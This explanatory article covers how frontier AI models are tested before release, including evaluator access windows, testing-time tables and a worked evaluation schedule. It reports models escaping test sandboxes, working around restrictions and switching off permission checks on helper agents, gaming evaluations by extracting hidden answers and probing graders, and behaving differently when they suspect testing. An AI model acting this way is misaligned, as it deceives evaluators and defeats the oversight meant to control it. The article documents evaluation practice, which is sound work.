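# Evaluation and pre-deployment testing time in AI model development cycles

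## What happens between the end of training and a model's release?

In pre-deployment testing, a developer examines an AI model before releasing it to customers or the public. The developer measures what the model can do, looks for ways it could cause or assist serious harm, tests the safeguards against that harm, and usually lets a few outside organisations run their own tests. The developer then decides whether and how to release the model, and publishes the results in a document called a *system card*. Developers test the most capable models of the day, called frontier models, most thoroughly.

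The length of this stage now matters in practice because large developers release models weeks or months apart, and a company's staff may already be using a model that the public cannot. Developers publish few dates for the individual steps and do not all measure testing time the same way, so a figure for it is hard to interpret without a definition.

On September 1, 2026, the US developer Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is only for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 200 pages long and shows most of the usual steps between training and release.

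### From training to a candidate model

In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends. The release came on September 1, so Anthropic had at most about three months to train on the newest data, do any post-training that followed, and test the finished model.

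The developer saves *checkpoints*, versions of the model at particular points in training (Anthropic calls them snapshots). A checkpoint that seems good enough to release becomes the candidate. Developers also make variants for testing, especially a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. Testers want this version because refusals hide what a model knows. A test result therefore applies to a particular checkpoint with a particular set of safeguards, and it carries over to the released product only to the extent that the product resembles the version tested. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted in the card.

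### Tests inside the company

Not every model gets the full set of tests. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of practice among its large member companies, some developers let models trained with less than a set amount of compute skip them, unless a model has a specialised ability that warrants a closer look. Developers may also run quick benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) during training and examine a model more closely if its scores jump.

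The Forum describes capability tests of increasing depth:

- A *relative* assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough to release.
- A *bottleneck* assessment checks whether the model can supply a particular skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique for a novice trying to make a biological weapon.
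- A *threat simulation* covers a long stretch of the attack. Novices attempt a safe stand-in for the dangerous procedure, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer compares how often they succeed.

Simulations give the most direct evidence but require the most resources, and the Forum doubts that running one for every model would be feasible or even informative.

These tests depend on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. A model that fails a task without internet access may pass it with access, so a low score may reflect a poor set-up rather than a weak model. The biology tests for Mythos 5.1 included automated tasks, such as designing RNA sequences, and evaluations run by people. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background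 make a known weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

Developers also test how a model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by getting out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier recent Claude models did that it suspected it was being tested. Such *evaluation awareness* can change how a model behaves, and Anthropic concedes that it makes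 behaviour in real use harder to predict.

In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. Much of this work targets the model's safeguards. Fable 5.1 works behind classifiers, programs that screen exchanges and block dangerous ones, and red teamers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past them. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Testers also have to measure how often classifiers block harmless requests. Anthropic accepted some of these false positives in exchange for a wider safety margin in cybersecurity. Red teamers also try prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read while it works, such as a web page.

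Evaluators need a version with few safeguards to test a model's raw ability, and the product as users will get it to test the safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5.1 for some purposes and Fable 5.1 for others.

### Outside testers

Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. *Third-party evaluators*, which are private or governmental organisations outside the developer, tested versions of the model with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. A few of the same evaluators work with developers across the industry.

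METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how much work a model can do on its own. It is best known for its "time horizon" measure, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Its role can go beyond testing a single model. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers for a review of the company's pace of AI development, which METR published in November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

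The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in areas that matter to national security and public safety.

Its US counterpart sits in the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a tiny division whose independence worries some critics. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it reported more than 40 evaluations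 in total, some of them on models that remained unreleased, and said developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developer did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk and produced the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that OpenAI has used in outside assessments.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several forms of outside work. In an independent evaluation, the assessor applies its own methods to an early checkpoint. Sometimes it can also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, which may show signs of deliberate underperformance. In another form, subject experts try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and rate its help. For gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI planned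 to publish, the company instead asked outsiders to review its methods. The experiments involved retraining the model to develop harmful abilities, and few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat them. The reviewers commented over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response.

According to the same document, outside assessors of unreleased OpenAI models sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI offers to pay them regardless of their results. Their methods are independent, but OpenAI reviews and approves their findings for confidentiality and factual accuracy before publication.

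How much outside testers find also varies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI, the US centre. The comparison covers only published findings, and CAISI may have reported problems privately.

External evaluators do not always test the version of a model that the public gets. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 under the name "Model 3 Early". According to the commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so testing it probably erred on the side of caution about research ability. The mismatch would be more worrying if the released model were more capable than the tested one.

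### Fixes, the decision and the system card

When a test finds a problem, the developer can train the model further, adjust its safeguards, or restrict who may use it. Further training creates a new checkpoint, and earlier test results may no longer hold for it. Changing a safeguard classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so the capability results still hold and only the safeguard tests need repeating.

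Someone must then decide whether to release the model, and how they do so varies between developers, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A developer may separate the people who make the decision from those who run the assessments, which shields the testers from direct pressure from the project. The decision-makers typically have the authority to stop a release and are formally responsible for accepting the remaining risk. At Anthropic, outside testers' findings also inform the launch decision.

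Developers can also restrict access to a model instead of releasing it to everyone or withholding it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic made Fable available to everyone, while vetted life scientists could apply for access to Mythos. The company promised a similar route for cybersecurity specialists "in the near future".

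The system card normally appears with the release. It combines test results with the developer's reasoning about risk. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas.

| Area | Examples of what the card covers | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Help with chemical and biological weapons; ability to automate AI research | Mostly Anthropic; METR also tested ability in AI research |
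| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting software flaws (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym); resistance of the safeguards to attack | Anthropic; outside testers also attacked the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections | Anthropic |
| Agentic safety (the model acting with tools) | Malicious coding, influence campaigns, prompt injection | Anthropic; outside red teamers on prompt injection |
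| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | Automated behavioural audit, honesty, review of training data, analysis of the model's internals | Anthropic; one incident came from an outside partner's testing |
| Model welfare | Interviews with the model, its preferences among tasks | Anthropic |
| Capabilities | Coding, mathematics, science, computer use, professional work | Mostly Anthropic, partly on benchmarks from partners and third parties |

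The incident in the alignment row illustrates what outside testing adds. A partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox and read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it. Some of the card's other results are inconclusive. In a simulated influence campaign, for example, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about manipulation. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion because the test appears to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets.

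### Which steps overlap

These steps take far less time in practice than they would one after another, because they overlap. Benchmarks can run on checkpoints while training continues, and engineers can build classifiers before the candidate exists. Outside evaluators often start on an early version. The Forum also describes limited deployments alongside further in-house tests when early signs point to minimal risk. In these deployments, a developer may give trusted partners early access or cap how much each user can do. Anthropic had early-access customers run their own tests on Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, before its launch.

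Some steps must happen in order. Developers cannot test the final checkpoint before it exists or retest a fix before it is made, and the release decision has to wait for the results it depends on. The chain of steps that cannot overlap is the *critical path*, and it sets the shortest possible total time. Making a test faster brings the release forward only if that test is on the critical path.

### Three ways to miscount the time

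An *access window* is the number of calendar days during which an outside evaluator can use an unreleased model. *Working time* is the time the evaluator actually spends testing, which can be much shorter. Suppose an evaluator has access for two weeks, but spends the first week waiting for a working connection and tests the model for only three days in the second. The access window is fourteen days and the working time is three. A published report could give either number as the length of the test.

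*Internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that made it, often begins before public release, and a delay to the release need not delay it. Part of the evidence in the card came from Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, which found that Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions or started helper agents with permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Staff were therefore already using the model while it was being assessed. Internal use has its own risks and can have its own review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on a review before internal deployment and notes on its coverage of unreleased models.

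The length of the *model cycle*, the time from one model to its successor, also depends on which model counts as the successor. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to a different product line, is dated September 22, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. The public cycle was therefore 21 days if one counts any major release, or 69 days if one counts only new versions of Fable.

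Neither figure measures how often Anthropic's researchers got a new model they could use to build the next one. Thezvi identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of what METR called Model 3, and notes that METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic referred to a newer internal model, Model 4. METR published that estimate four days before Mythos 5.2 came out. By this account, Anthropic's newest public model was at least one generation behind its newest internal model on the day it was released.

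## How long does testing take, and what share of a model cycle is it?

For models released between September 2024 and April 2026, published figures for outside testing range from three working days to four weeks, and most are between one and three weeks. Where releases in that period can reasonably be paired as successive, they came about seven to sixteen weeks apart. A single evaluator's test lasted 4% to 31% as long as the gap between releases. Each figure covers one outside group and excludes the developer's own tests, so none gives the length of the whole testing stage.

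### Published testing times

Some of the figures below come directly from OpenAI's system cards and METR's reports. The rest are second-hand, from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the Substack writer miclchen. They include all the figures for Anthropic's and Google's models and for OpenAI's models before o3. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it and advises readers to consult the original documents. Most of the list's figures come with a quotation from a system card or an evaluator's report.

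The time from an evaluator's first access to a model's release is an upper limit on testing time before launch, since the evaluator may have finished or lost access earlier.

| Model | Evaluator | What the figure measures | Days | Public release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside experts | Start of recruitment to launch; access window not stated | about 210 | March 2023 | miclchen |
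| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside testing groups | Access window | "a number of weeks" | February 2024 | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | Outside red teamers | Whole red-teaming period up to launch | about 70 | May 13, 2024 | miclchen |
| o1-mini | METR | First access to end of tests | 12 | September 12, 2024 | miclchen |
| o1-preview | METR | First access to end of tests | 6 | September 12, 2024 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Period of most of the reported work | about 7 | February 2025 | miclchen |
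| GPT-4.5 | METR | Access window | 7 | February 2025 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | Span of the work, by OpenAI's count | 15 | April 2025 | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | Span of the work, by METR's count | about 21 | April 2025 | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | METR | Span of the work | about 21 | August 7, 2025 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | METR | First access to release | 28 | August 7, 2025 | miclchen |
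| GPT-5 | Two red-teaming groups | Whole prompt-injection test | about 14 | August 7, 2025 | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | First access to release | 7 | September 29, 2025 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Span of the work | about 14 | November 19, 2025 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Whole test period | 8 | November 24, 2025 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Access window | 7 | November 24, 2025 | miclchen |
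| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | Length in working days | 3 | February 5, 2026 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Access window | 7 | February 5, 2026 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | First access to release | 12 | February 5, 2026 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Whole test period | 8 | April 23, 2026 | OpenAI |

Test lengths also depend on how days are counted. SecureBio's test ran from April 2 to April 9, which is eight days if both ends count. The twelve days for o1-mini, from August 28 to September 9, would be thirteen by that method. The three working days for Opus 4.6 could mean three days of actual testing, or access on three weekdays with a weekend in between, a five-day window.

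The Gemini entry is the vaguest. Google's testers had a checkpoint from February 2024, and miclchen dates the release to the same month, so some of the testers' "number of weeks" may have come after launch.

The rows stop at April 2026 and may not describe later models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. In a June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists what OpenAI supplied, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, but gives no dates. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026.

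### One evaluation, several lengths

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR published a log of its dealings with the company in November 2025:

- November 4: METR receives an early checkpoint.
- November 5: It receives a version with visible reasoning, and sends OpenAI a list of questions about the model and how OpenAI trained it.
- November 7: It receives a second checkpoint.
- November 10: OpenAI answers the most critical questions.
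- November 11: OpenAI confirms that the second checkpoint is the final one.
- November 12: OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally run the tests again.
- November 14: METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report for review.

OpenAI released the model on November 19, the date of its *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). METR says its evaluation took two weeks. It first got access 15 days before release, but had the final checkpoint for at most 12 of those days. It collected most of the results in its report after the bug warning, in the last week before release.

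In that time, METR's agents attempted 170 tasks, including 90 from its main software suite. An automated monitor checked 385 runs for cheating, and staff reviewed the 27 it flagged. They also examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. However, METR couldn't complete a fully matched comparison with OpenAI's own coding set-up, which might have brought out more of the model's ability.

OpenAI says METR's evaluation of o3 took 15 days, while METR, as quoted by miclchen, wrote of "only three weeks". One may have counted from first access and the other from the start of serious testing, but that is a guess.

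Calendar time is also a poor guide to effort. For GPT-5, OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, or about twelve hours per person. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had its red team test the model for several weeks, using more than 70 of its own specialists and software that scaled the tests to almost a million adversarial conversations. Two other groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors, its links to outside services, and reported 47 findings. OpenAI judged ten of them notable and changed its safeguards before release.

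In a July survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked AI companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had received before deployment. The answers included "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks". In November, the institute recorded one company's longest window as more than two weeks and at most three. These answers match the upper end of the table, as expected, since the question was about the longest window. A company could truthfully give the same answer even if every other evaluator had only three days.

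### Testing time against the gap between releases

Dividing a testing time by the gap between two public releases gives a rough idea of testing's share of a model cycle. For GPT-4.5 and o3, the table below uses the dates METR lists for its reports on them.

| Earlier model | Later model | Gap in days | Test of the later model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 27, 2025) | o3 (April 16, 2025) | 48 | METR, 15 days | 31% |
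| o3 (April 16, 2025) | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 113 | METR, 21 days | 19% |
| GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 19, 2025) | 104 | METR, 14 days | 13% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026) | 73 | UK AISI, 3 working days | 4% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026) | 73 | CAISI, 7 days | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 5, 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 23, 2026) | 49 | SecureBio, 8 days | 16% |

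The two ratios for Opus 4.6 differ by more than a factor of two, either because UK AISI and CAISI had different arrangements or because their time was counted differently. The choice of predecessor can change the ratio even more. Counting from GPT-4.5, which belongs to a different product line, gives o3 a gap of 48 days and a ratio of 31%. Counting from o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, gives a gap of 216 days and a ratio of 7%.

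The ratio of testing time to the gap between releases can also exceed 100%, unlike a true share of a cycle, because a developer may be testing one model while it releases another. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, less than a week before GPT-5, so METR's three weeks on GPT-5 were more than three times as long as the gap.

### Why the ratio is not the delay

The delay a test causes is the time between when the developer would have released the model without the test and when it actually did. People outside the company cannot observe when the model would have been released, or calculate it from testing's share of the model cycle.

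Suppose a test takes *t* days, and the other work before release, such as finishing the safeguards or writing the system card, takes *w* days and can run at the same time. The model is ready when both are done, so the test delays the release by max(0, *t* − *w*) days. SecureBio began its 8-day test of GPT-5.5 on April 2, and the model came out 21 days after that date. If OpenAI had other work to fill those 21 days anyway, *w* is 21 and the test caused no delay.

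Suppose SecureBio had found a problem that took *f* days to fix after the test. The delay would then be max(0, *t* + *f* − *w*). A 20-day fix would delay the release by 8 + 20 − 21 = 7 days, even though the test would still take 8 days, or 16% of the original 49-day gap.

The dates of the tests do not show which case is typical. METR finished testing the o1 models three days before their release. It shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release and a preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 14 days before release. These dates would fit a developer that waits for outside results, in which case the test may well be on the critical path. They would also fit a developer that sets a launch date first and gives evaluators whatever time is left, so that the launch date determines the length of the test.

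Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence for the second explanation. UK AISI received an early snapshot seven days before launch. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice", with "very rapid turnaround".

Adding up the evaluators' testing windows would measure effort, but it would overstate calendar time wherever the windows overlap. OpenAI describes tests of GPT-5.5 by SecureBio, CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research and Irregular, a security company. If five groups each tested for eight days at roughly the same time, they would do 40 evaluator-days of testing in little more than eight calendar days.

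On the other hand, the ratio can greatly understate delay. It leaves out in-house tests, repairs and the time needed to set up access, and developers sometimes hold a finished model much longer than any outside test lasts. The ratio also covers only public releases.

### What the published figures leave out

The biggest omission is the developer's own testing, which made up most of the work on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

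When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it wanted a worst-case forecast of OpenAI's abilities over the following six months. OpenAI might already have been using similarly capable models internally, so METR assumed a head start of 60 days. It chose this figure before OpenAI had shared any information about internal use. If the figure was right, METR's 15 days between first access and release covered only the last quarter of the head start. METR later received confidential information that made it more confident in its forecast, but the actual length of the head start is not public.

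Many outside tests also have no published length. METR lists twelve evaluations that it did in partnership with developers, but the table above has durations for only six of them. The dates of METR's reports don't show when testing ended, because some reports came out long after the model did. Its GPT-4o report came out in August 2024, almost three months after the model, and its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet also appeared well after the launch. OpenAI gives exact dates for SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 but none for the capability tests by CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular, or for Apollo's tests for deception.

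Developers have some control over what becomes public. OpenAI reviews assessors' findings before publication, and under its sample contract the terms of the agreement are also confidential. If those terms include the access dates, an evaluator may need permission to reveal the dates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of OpenAI's review, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

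This selection could overrepresent both very long and very short testing windows in the published figures, so its overall effect is unclear. Developers have a reason to publicise long windows, while evaluators have a reason to mention short ones because they explain the limits of the results. METR's mention of "only three weeks" for o3 sounds like such a caveat.

The mismatch between tested and released versions, already seen with Mythos 5.2, also affects these figures. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and o3. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differ slightly from the released model, and it plans to repeat its evaluations on the released version. Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26. When a developer replaces a checkpoint during testing, the stated time includes time spent on the earlier version.

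### Has testing time fallen from months to weeks?

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it about seven months later, in March 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report in contrasting six months of testing for GPT-4 with "just days" for o3. Taken at face value, that is a large drop in about two years.

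These figures measure different things. The seven months run from recruitment, possibly before any of the experts had used the model, until launch. The days for o3 seem to be the time individual testers were given, and METR's work alone spanned 15 days by OpenAI's count. GPT-4o's figure of about 70 days also describes a whole campaign, in which testers received successive versions of the model. That campaign continued for about six weeks after the launch.

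It is fairer to use one measure throughout, such as the days from an evaluator's first access, or first day of testing, to public release. The dates in miclchen's list and in OpenAI's and METR's documents allow this for eight cases. METR had 15 days for o1-mini, 9 for o1-preview, 28 for GPT-5 and 15 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had 7 days for Sonnet 4.5 and 11 for Opus 4.5. Apollo had 12 days for Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment of it. SecureBio had 21 days for GPT-5.5. Only METR's four weeks on GPT-5 reach the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

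These numbers do not decline steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models, the longest series from a single evaluator, rose between September 2024 and August 2025 and then fell back to its o1-mini level. UK AISI's testing time fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, but CAISI had a week with each, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

All eight cases are far shorter than GPT-4o's 70 days, which is some evidence that outside testing used to start earlier. But the 70 days are counted from when the first of many red teamers got access, while each later figure covers a single organisation that may not have been the first to get the model. A proper comparison would need the dates of a whole outside testing campaign for a recent model, or a single evaluator's access dates for GPT-4. METR did evaluate GPT-4, but its list of evaluations gives only the date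 of the report.

Like-for-like figures do not establish that testing time fell from months to weeks, but such a fall is still plausible for the testing stage as a whole. People involved in testing at OpenAI told the Financial Times that the work had become less thorough, and with releases seven weeks apart, a seven-month testing campaign for every model would mean running several at once. Individual outside evaluators already had only a week or two of access by September 2024, and there is no clear sign that this shortened further by April 2026.

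## Why do the tests take days or weeks?

Running the tests takes only a small part of the time. To measure a model's time horizon, METR launches about 1,000 runs, six for each task, which in theory finish in about a day. But the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the remaining time goes to work that people do before and after the runs, much of which has to be done in a fixed order.

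Developers' own capability tests take a similar time. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum estimated that a relative assessment, which relies mostly on automated benchmarks, takes days. It put a bottleneck assessment, for a model near a threshold of concern, at a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the candidate. A bottleneck assessment may involve automated and manual tests, technical analysis, expert review and sometimes another round of elicitation. Unexpected findings add time, so the Forum advises building some slack into the schedule. Its estimates don't cover threat simulations, outside assessments or tests of new safeguards.

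### Before the first scored run

An outside evaluator first needs a legal agreement and a working connection to the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest that common standards would reduce the time spent negotiating terms, and that a developer could appoint one person to coordinate the work. The developer's staff must also set up security measures, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which files. More computing power doesn't speed any of this up, but the two sides can do most of it before the model is finished so that it doesn't delay testing.

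Testers cannot set up their connection to a model until the model is available. They normally connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. With an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the API.

Testers then need to adapt the test software. A model attempts long tasks inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of each action. METR chooses between general-purpose scaffolds and coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex.

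During elicitation, METR looks for failures caused by a poor set-up, using a small set of development tasks kept separate from the scored ones. Testers run the model, read its failures, change the set-up and run it again. Several people can try different set-ups at the same time, but each round still depends on the results of the previous one. The process also has no natural end point, because another week of adjustments might always reveal more ability.

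An evaluation with few tasks can still take a long time. In September 2026, METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days and tested it on only five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still called the evaluation preliminary.

### Running the tasks

The runs are independent and could all happen at once, but developers set *rate limits*, which cap how much an evaluator can use the model in a given time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. They quickly reach their usage caps and can't run large or thorough evaluations before release. Evaluators who test a model at the same time could therefore slow one another down. A developer can reduce these delays by giving testers more computing power.

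More computing power lets testers do many runs at once, but it does much less to shorten a single long run, because the model has to see the result of one action before it can choose the next. METR's David Rein estimated in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that models take roughly 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each. Some scaffolds also have the model propose several actions, review them and pick the best. METR says its agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but an eight-hour run will still take about eight hours even if a hundred others are running at the same time.

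METR often has to restart runs because its software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or that a model could easily pass by cheating. It also increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Restarts lose more time when tasks are longer, since a fault near the end can waste many hours of running.

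### Reading the transcripts

Once the runs finish, people have to check what the scores mean. For example, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on its ReAct scaffold. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

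The estimated time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

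An automated scorer may check only whether the final answer is correct. To find out whether the model reached it legitimately, someone has to look at the *transcript*, the record of what the model wrote and did during the run. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, because a model that runs out partway can look less capable than it is.

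Reading a transcript can show that a model cheated, but not what it would have done if it hadn't cheated. METR believes that the wording of instructions and prompts affects how often models cheat. Testers could therefore learn more by rewriting a task and running it again, but they would then have to read the new transcripts too.

Evaluation awareness makes the transcripts harder to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them. Testers then have to work out how such a model would behave if it didn't know it was being watched. More time reading transcripts may help, but only up to a point. METR argues that a conventional pre-deployment evaluation can't establish whether models are simply getting better at evading monitoring, because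 testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

### Analysis and the developer's check

The statistical analysis can also go wrong. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake and lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% after correcting it. Results had become more sensitive to modelling choices as models approached the limits of the task suite. Evaluators can correct an analysis after their access to the model ends. A faulty task is a bigger problem because they need the model again to rerun it.

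Evaluators also need information from the developer. For instance, extra staff at METR could not have sped up OpenAI's warning about the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The developer usually reviews the write-up as well. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Review can become a substantial task when an evaluator has seen a lot of confidential material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR then had to describe the gaps without revealing what was in them. That investigation took 11 weeks in total, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

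A release doesn't have to wait for all of this. The developer needs the findings to decide whether to release, but a longer public report can come out later. However, any summary for the system card has to be ready when the card is.

### A worked schedule

As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator has 30 long tasks, about as many as METR's suite has, and runs each six times, for a total of 180 runs. If each run takes eight hours and the developer allows 30 at once, the evaluator needs six batches, or 48 hours.

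Suppose that 60 of the runs look suspicious and that two people each spend an hour reading every one, for a total of 120 hours. Five reviewers, each reading for six hours a day, finish in four days. They find a fault that affects five tasks, so the evaluator fixes it and repeats the 30 runs for those tasks. Ten of the new runs also need reading. For simplicity, a step that takes only part of a day counts as a full day.

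| Step | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Access, test software and elicitation | 3 |
| First runs | 180 runs, 30 at a time | 2 |
| First review | 120 hours of reading by five people | 4 |
| Fix | Repair of five tasks | 1 |
| Second runs | 30 runs, all at once | 1 |
| Second review | 20 hours of reading | 1 |
| Finish | Analysis, draft and developer's check | 3 |
| **Total** | | **15** |

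The total is 15 working days, or three weeks. Reading the transcripts takes longest, at five days, while running the tasks takes three. The fault affects only one task in six but adds three days, because the evaluator has to fix it, rerun the tasks and read the new transcripts, in that order.

Extra resources help less than one might expect:

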